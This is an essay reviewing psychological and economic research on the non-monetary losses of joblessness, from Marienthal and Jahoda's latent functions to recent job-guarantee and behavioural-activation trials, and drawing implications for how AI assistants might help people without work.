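# What AI Assistants Should Optimize for in the Lives of People Without Jobs

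## What a job provides besides pay

Most adults in industrial societies earn their living from a job, which also determines when they get up, whom they meet during the day and what they say when a stranger asks what they do. Psychologists have studied the loss of these things since the 1930s, mostly by comparing unemployed people with people in work. A person without a job may now spend more hours with an AI assistant than with any friend or employment office. The assistant could aim to help the person back into a job, keep them company, fill their day or simply do whatever they ask, and the company behind it decides which. That choice requires some idea of what people lose along with a job, and the classic evidence on this comes from an Austrian village.

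### Marienthal

Marienthal, a village near Vienna, had grown up around a textile factory, which closed department by department between July 1929 and February 1930. Demolition began a few days after the last looms stopped, and the former workers could see the rubble from their windows. By January 1932, 367 of the village's 478 households had nobody in work, and nearly all of these lived on unemployment relief or the smaller emergency payments that followed it. The average household on relief had 1.40 schillings a day for each adult man or his equivalent, at a time when a kilogram of horse meat cost 1.80.

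For *Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel wanted to combine statistics with close knowledge of daily life. Their team of ten psychologists put in about 120 working days in the village during the winter and spring of 1931–32. They opened a file on every family, recorded the life histories of 62 people, asked 80 people to account for a day hour by hour, and examined library records, club membership figures and the co-operative store's books. No researcher was to come only to observe, so they also handed out second-hand clothes, taught pattern design, ran a gymnastics class for girls and held a free medical clinic on Saturdays, taking notes throughout.

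The best-known results came partly by accident, when someone noticed near the end of the fieldwork that men crossed the main street more slowly than women did. The researchers then timed people from a window. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice and six didn't stop at all, while only five of 32 women stopped at least twice. Of 100 men, 88 wore no watch. On his time sheet, a 33-year-old man recorded getting his sons off to school and fetching wood and water, but wrote of the late morning only that "in the meantime midday comes around". He put down a full hour for a walk home of about 300 yards.

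Unemployed villagers had unlimited time but did less of what they had once fitted in after a shift. Lazarsfeld (1932) reported in *An unemployed village*, a first account of the research, that loans from the free library fell by half. Villagers also stopped reading newspapers, even free ones. Lazarsfeld called the extra time a "delusive gift". Jahoda and colleagues' explanation was that people with little free time think about how to use it, while people with unlimited time can put a task off until after lunch, then until the evening, until the day is gone.

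The women's days were quite different. Many had also worked in the factory, but housework still filled three-quarters of their mornings, and they kept their sense of time. The researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. They still wanted the factory back, although working there had meant doing the housework late into the night, and several insisted that money was not the only reason. "Stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive," a woman of twenty-nine told the team. The men had lost their timetable, activity and company all at once. The women still had a timetable and plenty to do but missed the company, so comparing the two groups helps to separate these losses.

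These findings may not apply beyond Marienthal. The researchers warned that they had studied manual workers in a single village where almost everyone was out of work, and that a lone unemployed person in a working town might fare differently. In a 1971 foreword, Lazarsfeld conceded that the team had never stated its sampling procedures and had probably never had good ones. People in Marienthal were also hungry as well as idle, and lived under a relief law that punished initiative. The authorities withdrew payments from one man who had made a little money playing the mouth organ. The researchers could not tell from watching people through a window how much of the damage came from lost routine and how much from poverty.

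### Five latent functions

Half a century later Jahoda turned these observations into a theory called the latent deprivation model. She borrowed the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between an institution's manifest functions, which are intended, and its latent functions, which are not. The manifest function of work is to earn money. Its five latent functions are to provide time structure, social contact, collective purpose, status and activity. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) describe how Jahoda understood each of them in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*.

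Time structure means having obligations that fix when things happen during the day and week. A bus driver on the early shift goes to bed at nine because the first bus leaves at five. Social contact means regular dealings with people outside the family, including people one would not have chosen, such as a colleague at the next till with different politics. Collective purpose is the sense of being useful to others and of sharing in aims larger than one's own. A hospital cleaner can have it because the ward cannot take patients until the floor is clean. Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others. Saying "I'm an electrician" at a party establishes it in a way that "I'm between jobs" does not. Activity means having to do things whether or not one feels like it, as when a postman walks his round in the rain.

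The postman also illustrates why it mattered so much to Jahoda that a job enforces these benefits. She believed that people drift into idleness without outside demands. She also thought that members of modern societies, who have followed someone else's timetable since kindergarten, cannot easily make their own when that one disappears. Hobbies, religion and voluntary work can each supply some of the five benefits, but a choir member has to decide every week whether to go, and on a bad evening may stay home. Needing a wage largely removes that decision. The time sheets from Marienthal offer some support for this view, because the few activities the men could name included washing the boys and feeding the rabbits, tasks where a child or an animal was waiting for them.

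In *The Experience of Community Programme, Unemployment and Employment*, Davies (1992) quotes Jahoda as saying that she knew of no other institution that combined all five and had "as compelling a manifest function as making one's living". Jahoda and Howard Rush went further, arguing that any job provides all five, whether or not the worker seeks them, and that they benefit even people who hate their jobs.

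That last step is hard to defend for many jobs today. In *Is any job better than no job?*, Beck, Warren and Lyonette (2024) point to on-call and platform workers whose hours change without warning, so they have some pay but very little time structure. Workers who are far overqualified for their jobs may also get little status from them. Jahoda's list fits a regular job with steady colleagues much better than employment in general, so a person who leaves an erratic job loses less than someone who leaves a regular one.

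### Fryer's rival view

The psychologist David Fryer objected that Jahoda's theory misjudges human nature by treating people as "goaded into action only by the necessity to earn a living". His agency restriction model assumes that people make plans, act on their surroundings and try to shape their future. Unemployment hurts them by restricting these efforts, chiefly through lack of money. A person without money cannot take the train to see a friend, pay a club subscription or buy the things that confer status in a consumer society, and living on benefits carries its own stigma. Uncertainty adds to the restriction, because nobody can plan around unemployment of unknown length. On this reading, the men on the main street of Marienthal were idle because they could afford almost nothing and risked their relief if they earned anything, not because they had forgotten how to organize a day.

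Some of the Marienthal figures fit Fryer's account. Lazarsfeld sorted the villagers by attitude and found that the "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month, the "resigned" 30 and the "broken" 23. But relief payments shrank the longer a person was out of work, so it is hard to separate the effect of low income from the effect of time.

Fryer based his view on interviews that he and a colleague, Payne, held with eleven unemployed people who were doing well. All eleven were busy with projects they cared about and held strong political, religious or personal values. Jahoda answered that they had found her five functions in unpaid work. She may have been right about the eleven, but if every contented jobless person must have found the functions somewhere else, no case can count against her theory. Fryer made this criticism two years later, in 1986. Davies considers Fryer's model even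 harder to test, because he never defined "agency" precisely.

Fryer also objected, as Beck and colleagues recount, that poverty was central to the 1933 book but minor in Jahoda's 1982 work. Jahoda justified the change by pointing to the rise in living standards between 1930s Austria and the Britain of her later years. Fryer thought the omission was convenient for British policymakers. The two theories can both be partly true, and *The Benefits of Work* (Aitken, Cannon, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) draws on 90 earlier sources to argue for combining them.

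An AI assistant designed around Jahoda's diagnosis might send a morning reminder to go for a walk, while one designed around Fryer's would help people with a benefits claim, a debt or a job application, and leave them to run their own days.

### Who lives without a job

Labour statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and are looking for it. They classify retirees, students, homemakers, full-time carers and people too ill to work as outside the labour force. These groups have little in common besides not having paid work.

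Unemployed people want a job and usually need the money. They are also fully subject to the social expectation that able-bodied adults should have a job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without jobs, cites a recent American poll in which 67% of respondents thought that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. In *The need for work*, Paul and Batinic (2010) surveyed a representative sample of 998 Germans and found that the unemployed reported less status than every other group. Retirees, students and homemakers, taken together, did not differ significantly from employees in the status they reported.

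Retirees escape most of the stigma, and many have a pension. But Paul and colleagues found that they lacked the latent functions of work almost as much as unemployed people did, though they were not as short of money. Carers and homemakers are more like the women of Marienthal. Their days are full of fixed tasks, but they earn no wage for them and often have few adults to talk to. Some depend on a partner's income, which Chan and colleagues note can make it harder to leave an unhappy relationship.

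People who cannot work because of illness or disability did not choose their situation and cannot change it by looking for a job. Research on the latent functions is less useful for understanding them because Paul and colleagues deliberately left them out of their comparison, along with "discouraged workers" who would take a job but have given up looking. People with independent means, by contrast, are a small group who can choose whether to work. According to Chan and colleagues, the vast majority of lottery winners keep working, even after large wins.

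Automation may enlarge some of these groups, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to the Head Topics article *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Retirees, carers and the long-term unemployed already use AI assistants, so the question of how assistants should treat people without jobs doesn't depend on how economists settle this.

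### What "optimize for" can mean

AI systems differ in ways that matter to someone with nothing scheduled. An assistant is a general-purpose AI system that people use mainly to get things done, such as drafting a letter or comparing pension options. A companion is a system that its makers design for friendship, romance or emotional support, or that its users turn to mainly for these. A proactive agent is an assistant that acts without waiting for a request each time. For example, it might notice a medical appointment, book the bus and send a message at eight in the morning. These terms describe uses more than products, and one app can serve a lonely user in all three ways. Because a proactive agent can start the user's day without being asked, it comes closer than an ordinary assistant to doing what an employer does, but it also has more power to intrude.

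"Optimizes for" can mean three different things when applied to these systems, and people who argue about the subject often switch between these meanings.

The training signal is the score developers use to shape a model. During training, they score its outputs and adjust its parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people who compare two replies, a second model that predicts such judgements, users' thumbs-up clicks, or an automatic check that a task succeeded.

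A written specification is a developer's description of how the model should behave, for instance that it should be honest or respect a user's long-term interests. It affects the model only when developers write training examples from it, grade outputs against it or put parts of it in the model's instructions, and the model can fall short of it at each of these steps.

The product metric is the number a company uses to judge whether the product is succeeding, such as daily users, minutes of use or renewed subscriptions. The model may never receive this number, but managers use it to decide which version to release, how often the app sends notifications and whether a conversation ends with an invitation to carry on.

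Suppose a man who lost his job in the spring asks an assistant on Monday evening to plan his Tuesday. A reviewer grading replies to train the assistant may prefer the warmest and most detailed plan, while the assistant's written specification may favour one that gets him out of the house and among other people. If he follows the second plan, spends Tuesday at his old football club and does not open the app again until Friday, the plan has served him well even though the company's usage figures have gone down.

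## When life without a job goes well and when it goes badly

Unemployed people are on average less happy and less healthy than people with jobs. Joblessness may harm them, but ill and depressed people are also more likely to lose a job and less likely to find another. Factory closures help separate the two explanations because healthy and sick workers alike lose their jobs. Browning and Heinesen (2012), whose results Chan and colleagues review, followed Danish workers who had lost their jobs this way. The workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year of the closure and still 11% higher twenty years later, despite Denmark's strong welfare system. Other research in the review found that mental health and life satisfaction fall more after job loss than the lost income can explain, and that the damage grows as unemployment continues.

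Joblessness therefore harms people. Whether the harm comes from lacking Jahoda's five latent functions is a separate question, and the answer affects what an assistant should try to replace.

### How much the latent functions explain

Paul and colleagues pooled 106 studies published between 1980 and 2019, most of them from Australia, North America and western Europe. Some, covering 48,414 people, compared how much structure, contact, purpose, status and activity people with and without jobs reported. Others, covering 47,232 people, related the same reports to mental health, measured with questionnaires on distress, depression, anxiety, self-esteem and life satisfaction.

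The table gives the main results. The two "gap" columns show how far each group falls behind employed people, in standard deviations so that different questionnaires can be compared. A gap of 0.94 in status means the average employed person reports more status than roughly 83% of unemployed people. For each item, the last column shows how much mental health differs, also in standard deviations, between people who are one standard deviation apart on that item but alike on the other five.

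| | Gap, unemployed | Gap, retired | Correlation with mental health | Independent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | none found | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | none found | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Unemployed people were worse off on every item, and the gap was by far the largest for status. Money had the strongest independent link to mental health, which counts against Jahoda's later view that modern welfare states had made poverty a minor part of the problem. Social contact and activity were each linked to better mental health, but added little once the researchers accounted for the other items. All six items together explained 19% of the variation in mental health, so most of it has other causes.

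Jahoda's list of latent functions is consistent with how retirees fare if some items on it matter much more than others. Averaged over the five functions, retirees were 0.70 standard deviations behind employed people, slightly further than the unemployed at 0.61. If losing these functions were enough to make people miserable, retirees should be doing as badly as the unemployed, and most are not. However, retirees lose mainly contact and activity, which have the smallest independent weights, and they keep their financial position and nearly all of their status.

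*The Benefits of Work*, whose 90 sources cover 69,723 people, tests the explanation more directly. It calculates how much of the difference in well-being between employed and unemployed people disappears after allowing for differences in money and the latent functions. For psychological distress, the whole difference disappeared, and money and every latent function except activity helped explain it. For life satisfaction, only part of the difference disappeared, and only money, purpose and status helped explain it. Money was especially closely related to life satisfaction.

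Neither meta-analysis can establish cause. Depression itself may make a person feel useless and lose track of the day. Paul and colleagues used only one measurement from each study, even where the original researchers had followed people for years, so their figures cannot show which came first. They also found some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, though correcting for this did not change their conclusions. A better test is to give jobs to some people and not to others, and economists have now done this at least twice with the latent functions in mind.

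### A job in a refugee camp

In late 2017 about 780,000 Rohingya fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and settled in camps in southern Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal employment. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues offered some of these refugees a part-time job. Only 11% of their sample had worked in the previous month. People spent about eight hours of the waking day on leisure, including napping and sitting idle, and 78% met the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire.

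The researchers recruited 745 adults in 149 blocks of the camps and randomly assigned each block to one of three groups for eight weeks. The control group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a short survey. The cash group received 450 taka a week for the same survey, which the researchers estimated was enough to at least double what a refugee could consume. The work group earned an average of 450 taka a week for working three days. On each of those days, they walked round their block four times and marked on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as fetching water or sitting at a tea stall. This took about two and a half hours a day, and the researchers explained that aid organisations would use the figures to plan services. Since the cash and work groups received the same amount, any difference between them should reflect the work.

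Hussam and colleagues combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability into one index. Compared with the control group, work raised this index by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by 0.06, which is small enough to be due to chance. Depression severity fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers and hardly changed among those who received only cash. Other researchers had found that a year of weekly counselling reduced depression severity among Rohingya mothers in the same camps by 0.15 standard deviations. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where wanting to please the interviewer would not have raised their scores.

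Life satisfaction was an exception, rising by 0.23 standard deviations with cash and 0.29 with work, which are too close to tell apart. This fits the meta-analytic finding that money matters especially for how people judge their lives as a whole.

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered one more week of work and asked for the lowest wage each worker would accept, using a procedure that gave the workers a reason to answer honestly. In the abstract of the published article, Hussam and colleagues report that 66% were willing to give up cash payments to keep working for free. In the working paper, about 70% of all workers would do the extra week for nothing, and 55% preferred an unpaid week of work to 200 taka for answering a brief survey. The average refugee had about 200 taka in savings.

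It is less clear which part of the job helped. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days, instead of telling them their schedule week by week, made no difference to their well-being. Workers had about half a conversation more per day than the cash group, but that difference could be due to chance. People who had been the most idle beforehand gained no more than the rest. The clearest difference was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men ranked themselves higher within the family when they worked and, if anything, lower when they received only cash, while women's ratings rose somewhat with either. Just having a job does not seem to have been enough, because workers reported lower well-being with each day since their last shift.

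These results favour status, at least in the eyes of one's family, over structure, contact or activity, but the tests of the alternatives were weak. For example, everyone in the work group had some structure from the job itself, with or without a calendar.

Hussam and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn against applying the numbers elsewhere. The refugees could not legally take another job and had few other ways to spend the day. The work was light and lasted only two months, and the employer was kind. Women made up only 30% of the sample, and they took part only if their husbands agreed. An unemployed person in Manchester can join a club, take a course or watch television, and might not be willing to count neighbours without pay. One observation may still apply more widely. The refugees could have organised a similar activity themselves but had not, and the researchers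 concluded that much of the task's value came from doing it for an employer. An app that suggests four walks around the block would provide exercise and a timetable, but not an employer waiting for the results.

### The job guarantee in Marienthal

Marienthal itself provides evidence from a rich country. Between October 2020 and March 2024, the regional employment service guaranteed a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months and lived in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

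After about eight weeks of preparation, some participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise. There they renovated furniture, maintained public gardens and helped elderly residents, for at least the collectively bargained minimum wage. The organisers adapted hours and tasks to people's health and other obligations. Participants could turn down a job without losing their benefits, but no one who was offered one did.

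Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs with similar ages, schooling and work histories, and drew lots to decide who in each pair would start the programme four months earlier. Kasy and Lehner surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the early starters had begun their jobs. On an index from 0 to 1 that combines financial strain with Jahoda's latent functions, the early starters averaged 0.68 and the others 0.57. Relief from financial strain and a sense of recognition improved most. Activity, contact, purpose and time structure also rose, but only 43 people answered these questions, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Because the early starters had been employed on only about half of the days since the programme began, the effect of holding a job may be about twice as large.

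The benefits were still present a year later, when participants averaged 0.65 on the same index, against 0.52 for similar long-term unemployed people in nearby towns, though fewer than a third of those contacted in the nearby towns replied. Over the whole programme, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 days for their counterparts elsewhere. The later journal version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* puts the cost at €237 per participant per month. *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing, Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (Lehner and Kasy, 2025) reports that the Austrian finance minister has since announced €50 million for a wider rollout.

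The Marienthal trial had no group that received extra money without a job, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from higher income. Some of it must have, because the early starters' monthly income was 1,280 euros, compared with 888 euros for those still waiting. The trial also found no clear improvements in anxiety, depression or physical health. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a temporary job guarantee had no measurable short-run effect on health. In richer countries, then, a guaranteed job seems to improve people's finances and social standing sooner than their health.

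The people waiting for the second round had only just begun their training, but they already reported higher social status than unemployed people in the other towns and said that their well-being was improving. The training may have helped, or knowing that a job was coming may have been enough.

### Whether people chose it

The people in both experiments wanted work, but many people without a job do not, and their lives look quite different. In the American surveys that Chan and colleagues review, more than 90% of retirees are satisfied with their lives. Wang (2007) tracked people through retirement and found that well-being hardly changed for about 70% of them. It dipped and then recovered for about 25%, and rose for the remaining 5%, many of whom had left stressful jobs. No group declined permanently, although the samples included only people who had lived at least about eight years after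 retiring.

Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced to stop working by illness, dismissal or the need to care for someone. Their well-being falls much as it does among unemployed people. Those who retired by choice are not worse off for being out of work, and in several countries they report better physical and mental health than those forced out, even after researchers allow for differences in income, earlier health and type of job.

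Chosen retirement also has downsides. Rohwedder and Willis (2010) compared countries with different pension rules and found that early retirement lowers cognitive ability, perhaps because people stop using it. Retirees report slightly less purpose on average. But people who leave physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often report more purpose, which is hard to reconcile with Jahoda's claim that any job provides it.

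Ciciolla, Curlee and Luthar (2017) found that mothers' well-being depended mainly on whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers at home who wanted a job were doing worst, even compared with mothers who worked because they needed the money and would rather have been at home. A mother's routine may therefore be the same whether she is glad to be at home or badly wants a job.

Lottery winners are useful to study because they receive money at random and are free to decide whether to keep working. Between 85% and 89% of winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. In one American study, the average prize was worth $7.2 million in today's money, and even those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Older winners were more likely to stop, and people whose jobs were rewarding or central to their identity were more likely to stay. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks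 of unpaid leave or cut their hours instead of quitting.

Most lottery winners keep working without the financial pressure that Jahoda thought people needed, though they do so in jobs they already had, with colleagues who expect them. This is better evidence that people value work than that they need to be forced into it. Some may also have kept working because their friends and neighbours all work.

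None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of choice. People who retire by choice probably have better pensions, better health and more plans, and the researchers could not fully measure these advantages. But the same pattern appears among retirees and mothers, whose circumstances have little else in common.

### The norm to work

Some of the harm of unemployment comes from other people's expectation that healthy adults should work. The best evidence comes from people who go straight from unemployment into retirement, when they are no longer expected to have a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their income and daily routine stayed essentially the same. Van de Kraats and colleagues (2024) found that depression among unemployed Europeans fell by 23% when they passed the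 early retirement age, without a significant rise in government payments or social activity.

These people got a different answer to the question of what they do, but no timetable, team or useful task. They may also have been relieved to stop sending off applications, receiving rejections and having to satisfy an employment office, so status may not explain all of the improvement. Still, latent functions other than status can explain very little of it, because they barely changed.

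Comparisons between places support this explanation. Gedikli and colleagues (2023) pooled 29 studies and found that unemployment harms well-being more in countries with a stronger norm to work. In a British study that Chan and colleagues review, unemployment did less harm to people whose partner was also unemployed, or who lived in a region where many people of their own sex were out of work. Men usually suffer more than women. Living with a partner made unemployment worse for German men and easier for German women, which suggests that many men still feel they ought to be the breadwinner.

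High unemployment in an area may ease the shame of being out of work, but the Danish research on factory closures found a larger effect on mortality where local unemployment was high. Widespread automation might therefore make joblessness less shameful while leaving people in worse material trouble. If automation affected only some occupations, even the reduction in shame would be doubtful, because people who lost their jobs would still live among neighbours who had kept theirs.

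### Disagreement about social contact

Chan and colleagues doubt that the loss of colleagues is among the worst parts of losing a job, though most people would expect it to be. In the European studies they cite, unemployed people see friends and family as often as before, and are sometimes more likely than employed people to be among the most sociable. Unemployed people do drop out of clubs and expensive outings, but mainly because they are short of money. Some also avoid people with jobs out of shame, and socialise mostly with others who are out of work. Chan and colleagues conclude that social contact does not seem to be an independent benefit of employment.

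Social contact has a larger role in the meta-analyses. Unemployed people reported 0.39 standard deviations less of it, and in *The Benefits of Work* this helped to explain their greater distress. But its independent weight in the results of Paul and colleagues is 0.05, which is practically nothing, and retirees, who lose the most contact, are mostly content.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of contact. The European studies counted time with friends and family, whereas Jahoda meant contact with people outside the family. A man who loses his warehouse job may see more of his brother but stop talking to anyone from another part of town. Company can also matter despite its low independent weight. People usually have to meet others to be useful to them or respected by them, so some of the value of colleagues may appear in the statistics as purpose or status. If so, people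 miss colleagues more for relying on them and noticing their work than for their conversation. A companion app can supply conversation at any hour, but this evidence suggests that conversation is the smaller part of the loss.

### How many hours are enough

A substitute for a job may not have to fill the week. In several studies that Chan and colleagues review, older people who volunteered for as little as one hour a week were healthier and more satisfied with their lives, and going beyond two hours added little. The benefits were greater when volunteers did a variety of things and felt appreciated. People who are already healthy and sociable are more likely to volunteer, which probably exaggerates the effect. A thirty-year-old with rent to pay may also need much more than a retiree does.

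The camp job took only about seven and a half hours a week, which shows that this amount can be enough. Nobody in the experiment worked two hours or twenty, so it doesn't show whether this is the minimum. Paul and colleagues note that among employed people, longer weekly hours go with more of the latent functions. But more hours are not always better. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, while those who bring up their grandchildren are often under strain.

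If a few hours are enough, free time is less obviously the problem. Hsee, Yang and Wang (2010), whose work Hussam and colleagues cite, showed in experiments that people suffer when they have to sit in a room with nothing to do, but unemployed people are rarely in that position. Knabe and colleagues (2010) found that employed and unemployed people felt about the same, on average, during the day. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives, but they had more time for leisure, and many people don't enjoy being at work. An unemployed woman may have a pleasant afternoon in the park and still think her life is going badly. An assistant that fills her afternoons with more pleasant things to do will improve the part of her life that unemployment has damaged least.

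### What an assistant can reach

An assistant would first need to find out whether someone without a job wants one. Two men of 61, one who retired early and one whose employer dismissed him, may both ask for something to do on Thursdays. The retired man may want a walking group. The dismissed man may want a vacancy, or a course that leads to one, and could take the suggestion of a walking group to mean that the assistant doesn't expect him to work again. An assistant can ask whether a person wants work and can help widen their options, for instance by finding a part-time job that fits around a bad back, but it can't change the fact that someone was dismissed rather than choosing to leave.

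An assistant can also help people find other roles, such as volunteering. It can find a food bank that needs a driver on Fridays, fill in the form and work out the bus route. But the role still depends on the food bank needing a driver and on someone there noticing if the volunteer doesn't turn up. The evidence on volunteering gives designers some reason to aim modestly, since one regular commitment of an hour or two may do more good than a full calendar of solitary activities.

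Software can do very little to change the norm that people should work. People felt better when they moved from unemployment into retirement because an institution had reclassified them and others accepted it, and no app can do that. Software can at least avoid adding to the pressure. A daily message about the job search would remind a 63-year-old woman who has stopped looking that she is supposed to have a job.

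Money has the largest independent weight of the six items in the table. An assistant can help by checking which benefits a person qualifies for, drafting an appeal against a refusal or planning the repayment of a debt, but governments decide how much those benefits are worth, and the amount matters a great deal. After factory closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European workers, who have stronger safety nets. In American states, more generous unemployment benefits were associated with fewer suicides. Activity has the smallest weight, although it is by far the easiest item for software to supply. A designer who could build only one feature for unemployed people would therefore have better grounds for choosing help with benefits claims than reminders to go for a walk.

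## Time structure and activity: what planning help can and cannot replace

Software can fill a week's calendar in seconds, but a calendar only records obligations and does not create them, so time structure may be harder for an assistant to restore than it looks. In Paul and colleagues' figures, time structure has five times the independent weight of activity. An Australian study of unemployed people by Creed and Macintyre, which Chan and colleagues review, also found time structure more predictive than activity. Financial strain was the best predictor of well-being, and time structure also predicted it, but regular activity did not.

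### Why a job's hours bind

A nurse who is due on the ward at seven gets up whether or not she feels like it. If she stays in bed, a colleague has to work past the end of the night shift, the manager rings, and she may lose pay. An unemployed man who types "7:00, gym" into his phone faces none of these consequences if he doesn't go. He can move the gym to eight, then delete it at nine, and the assistant will rearrange the rest of his day. A calendar gave the workers in the refugee camp no added benefit, perhaps because people were already expecting them.

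Retirees have no employer, yet Paul and colleagues found that they reported about as much time structure as people with jobs. Some may keep good routines by themselves, and others may have a partner who eats at one o'clock, a grandchild to collect on Wednesdays or a choir that meets on Thursdays. Either way, Jahoda was too pessimistic about people's ability to structure their time without a boss. But most retirees saw the change coming for years and are not short of money, while a person who has just lost a job may be anxious and depressed, which makes any plan harder to carry out.

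### From a plan to an appointment

Planning can help even when nobody enforces the plan. In *Bridging the Intention-Behavior Gap?* (2019), Abel, Burger and colleagues asked a randomly chosen group of unemployed young South Africans to write a detailed job-search plan. The planners sent 15% more applications than the others and used a wider range of search methods, without spending more time searching. Their employment rate was 26% higher. An assistant could easily help with a plan like this, and could revise it each week as replies came in.

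An assistant can also break a task into parts small enough to start. "Find a job" is too big to do in one sitting, so the first step might be to ring a haulage firm about a vacancy. If that step takes only five minutes, the person has less reason to put it off.

Prompts are less promising. Abel and colleagues sent some of the planners weekly reminders and gave others a partner for support, and neither addition worked better than the plan alone. Reminders help people who forget, but someone with an empty day has usually remembered the task and does not want to do it, and another notification gives them no new reason to.

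Follow-up requires a little more of the user, who has to answer. An assistant that asks on Thursday how Wednesday's phone call went may help the user notice that they have avoided the call three times, and it can suggest a smaller step. But the user can ignore the question or lie with less embarrassment than they would feel with a friend.

An assistant can go further by arranging for the user to meet someone who will notice if they don't come. It can find a walking group, check that the group takes beginners, write to the organiser and work out the bus. Once the organiser replies "see you at the bridge at ten", the user has an obligation to another person. From then on, the organiser's expectation is the main thing holding the user to the plan, and it would remain if the user deleted the assistant. But adding a person doesn't automatically help, as the failure of the partners in South Africa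 shows. A partner who only offers encouragement may matter less than one who can't start without the user.

### Behavioural activation

Psychologists have tested behavioural activation, which treats low mood by scheduling rewarding activity, much more thoroughly than any other form of planning help. *Impact of Collaborative Care on Depression in Patients Aged 60+* summarises the theory behind it, which Peter Lewinsohn proposed in 1974. People who get little reward from what they do withdraw from it, which leaves them with even less reward and lowers their mood further. Patients therefore start with the activity, which is meant to improve their mood. It works about as well as full cognitive behavioural therapy, and people with less specialised training can deliver it, which makes it a natural model for software.

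The BASIL+ trial tested behavioural activation on people who resemble isolated retirees. Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural activation to mitigate the psychological impacts of COVID-19 restrictions*, recruited 435 people aged 65 and over through general practices in England and Wales. All were socially isolated and had at least two long-term illnesses and some symptoms of depression. Trained support workers offered half of them up to eight weekly phone calls. The worker and the participant identified valued activities the participant had stopped doing, planned how to resume or replace them, and worked towards a balanced daily routine. The other half received their usual care and pointers to self-help material.

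After three months, the people who had received calls scored 1.65 points lower on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire. The researchers had considered a difference of 1.3 points worth achieving. But participants knew which group they were in, and the trial took place during the pandemic, when many normal activities were impossible. Their average age was 76, so the result applies better to retirees than to people in their fifties who want a job.

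A weekly call from a kind person might cheer someone up without any plan, so a smaller American trial reviewed in *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies* gave everyone company. Some housebound older adults had video sessions of behavioural activation with a lay coach, and the others had friendly video visits. Loneliness fell further in the group that made plans. Planning therefore seems to add something to conversation, although both groups were talking to a person.

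The caller may still matter a great deal. Newbronner, Bosanquet and colleagues (2025), in *Process evaluation of the BASIL+ trial*, interviewed 24 participants and 16 support workers. One participant said that without the phone call they would have "still been a cabbage sat on the settee". Others found it satisfying to set modest goals and meet some of them, which an assistant could plausibly support. Many had joined because they hoped the research would help other people, and they completed the programme even when they had not thought they needed it. Some may have kept going partly because they felt the researchers were relying on them, a reason that users of a commercial app would not have.

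The choice of activities also matters. *Risk-targeted behavioral activation for the management of work disability*, a feasibility study of people off work with both pain and depression, focused on activities participants had given up since their injury rather than merely pleasant ones. This seems a sensible rule for unemployed people too, since their free time is often pleasant enough already. An assistant could ask what a person used to do during the week before suggesting anything new.

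### Evidence from unemployed people, and from software alone

There is much less research on programmes for unemployed people. *Interventions to Foster Mental Health and Reintegration in Individuals Who Are Unemployed* (2025) started with more than 4,000 articles, of which 17 met its criteria. The programmes in those 17 articles vary widely and often combine help with mood and job search.

One such programme, developed in the United States, has also had good results in Finland. In *Results from a Nationwide Evaluation Study of Labor Market-Integrative Health Promotion*, Hollederer and Jahn (2023) tested a German version against a waiting list. Participants reported higher life satisfaction and better general health soon after the course, but the gain in life satisfaction was barely statistically significant. The trial began with 94 people and had data from only 65 at the end.

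A more recent American trial comes closer to what an app company might build. *Job Coaching and Smartphone-Based Cognitive Behavioral Techniques for Returning to Work* (2026) tested DRIVEN, a programme that gave unemployed job seekers six weeks of cognitive behavioural exercises on a phone and three one-hour video sessions with a coach. The comparison group received job-search articles by email. This design can show whether the whole package is better than the articles, but not whether the app would work without the coach, which a company planning to offer the app alone would need to know.

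Trials with depressed people give a partial answer. In *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2021), Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues pooled 39 trials of online therapy programmes, some with a human guide and some without. By the end of treatment, guided users scored 0.8 points lower than unguided ones on the questionnaire used in BASIL+, but this advantage had disappeared six months later. People with mild symptoms did almost as well without a guide, while those with more severe depression benefited more from one.

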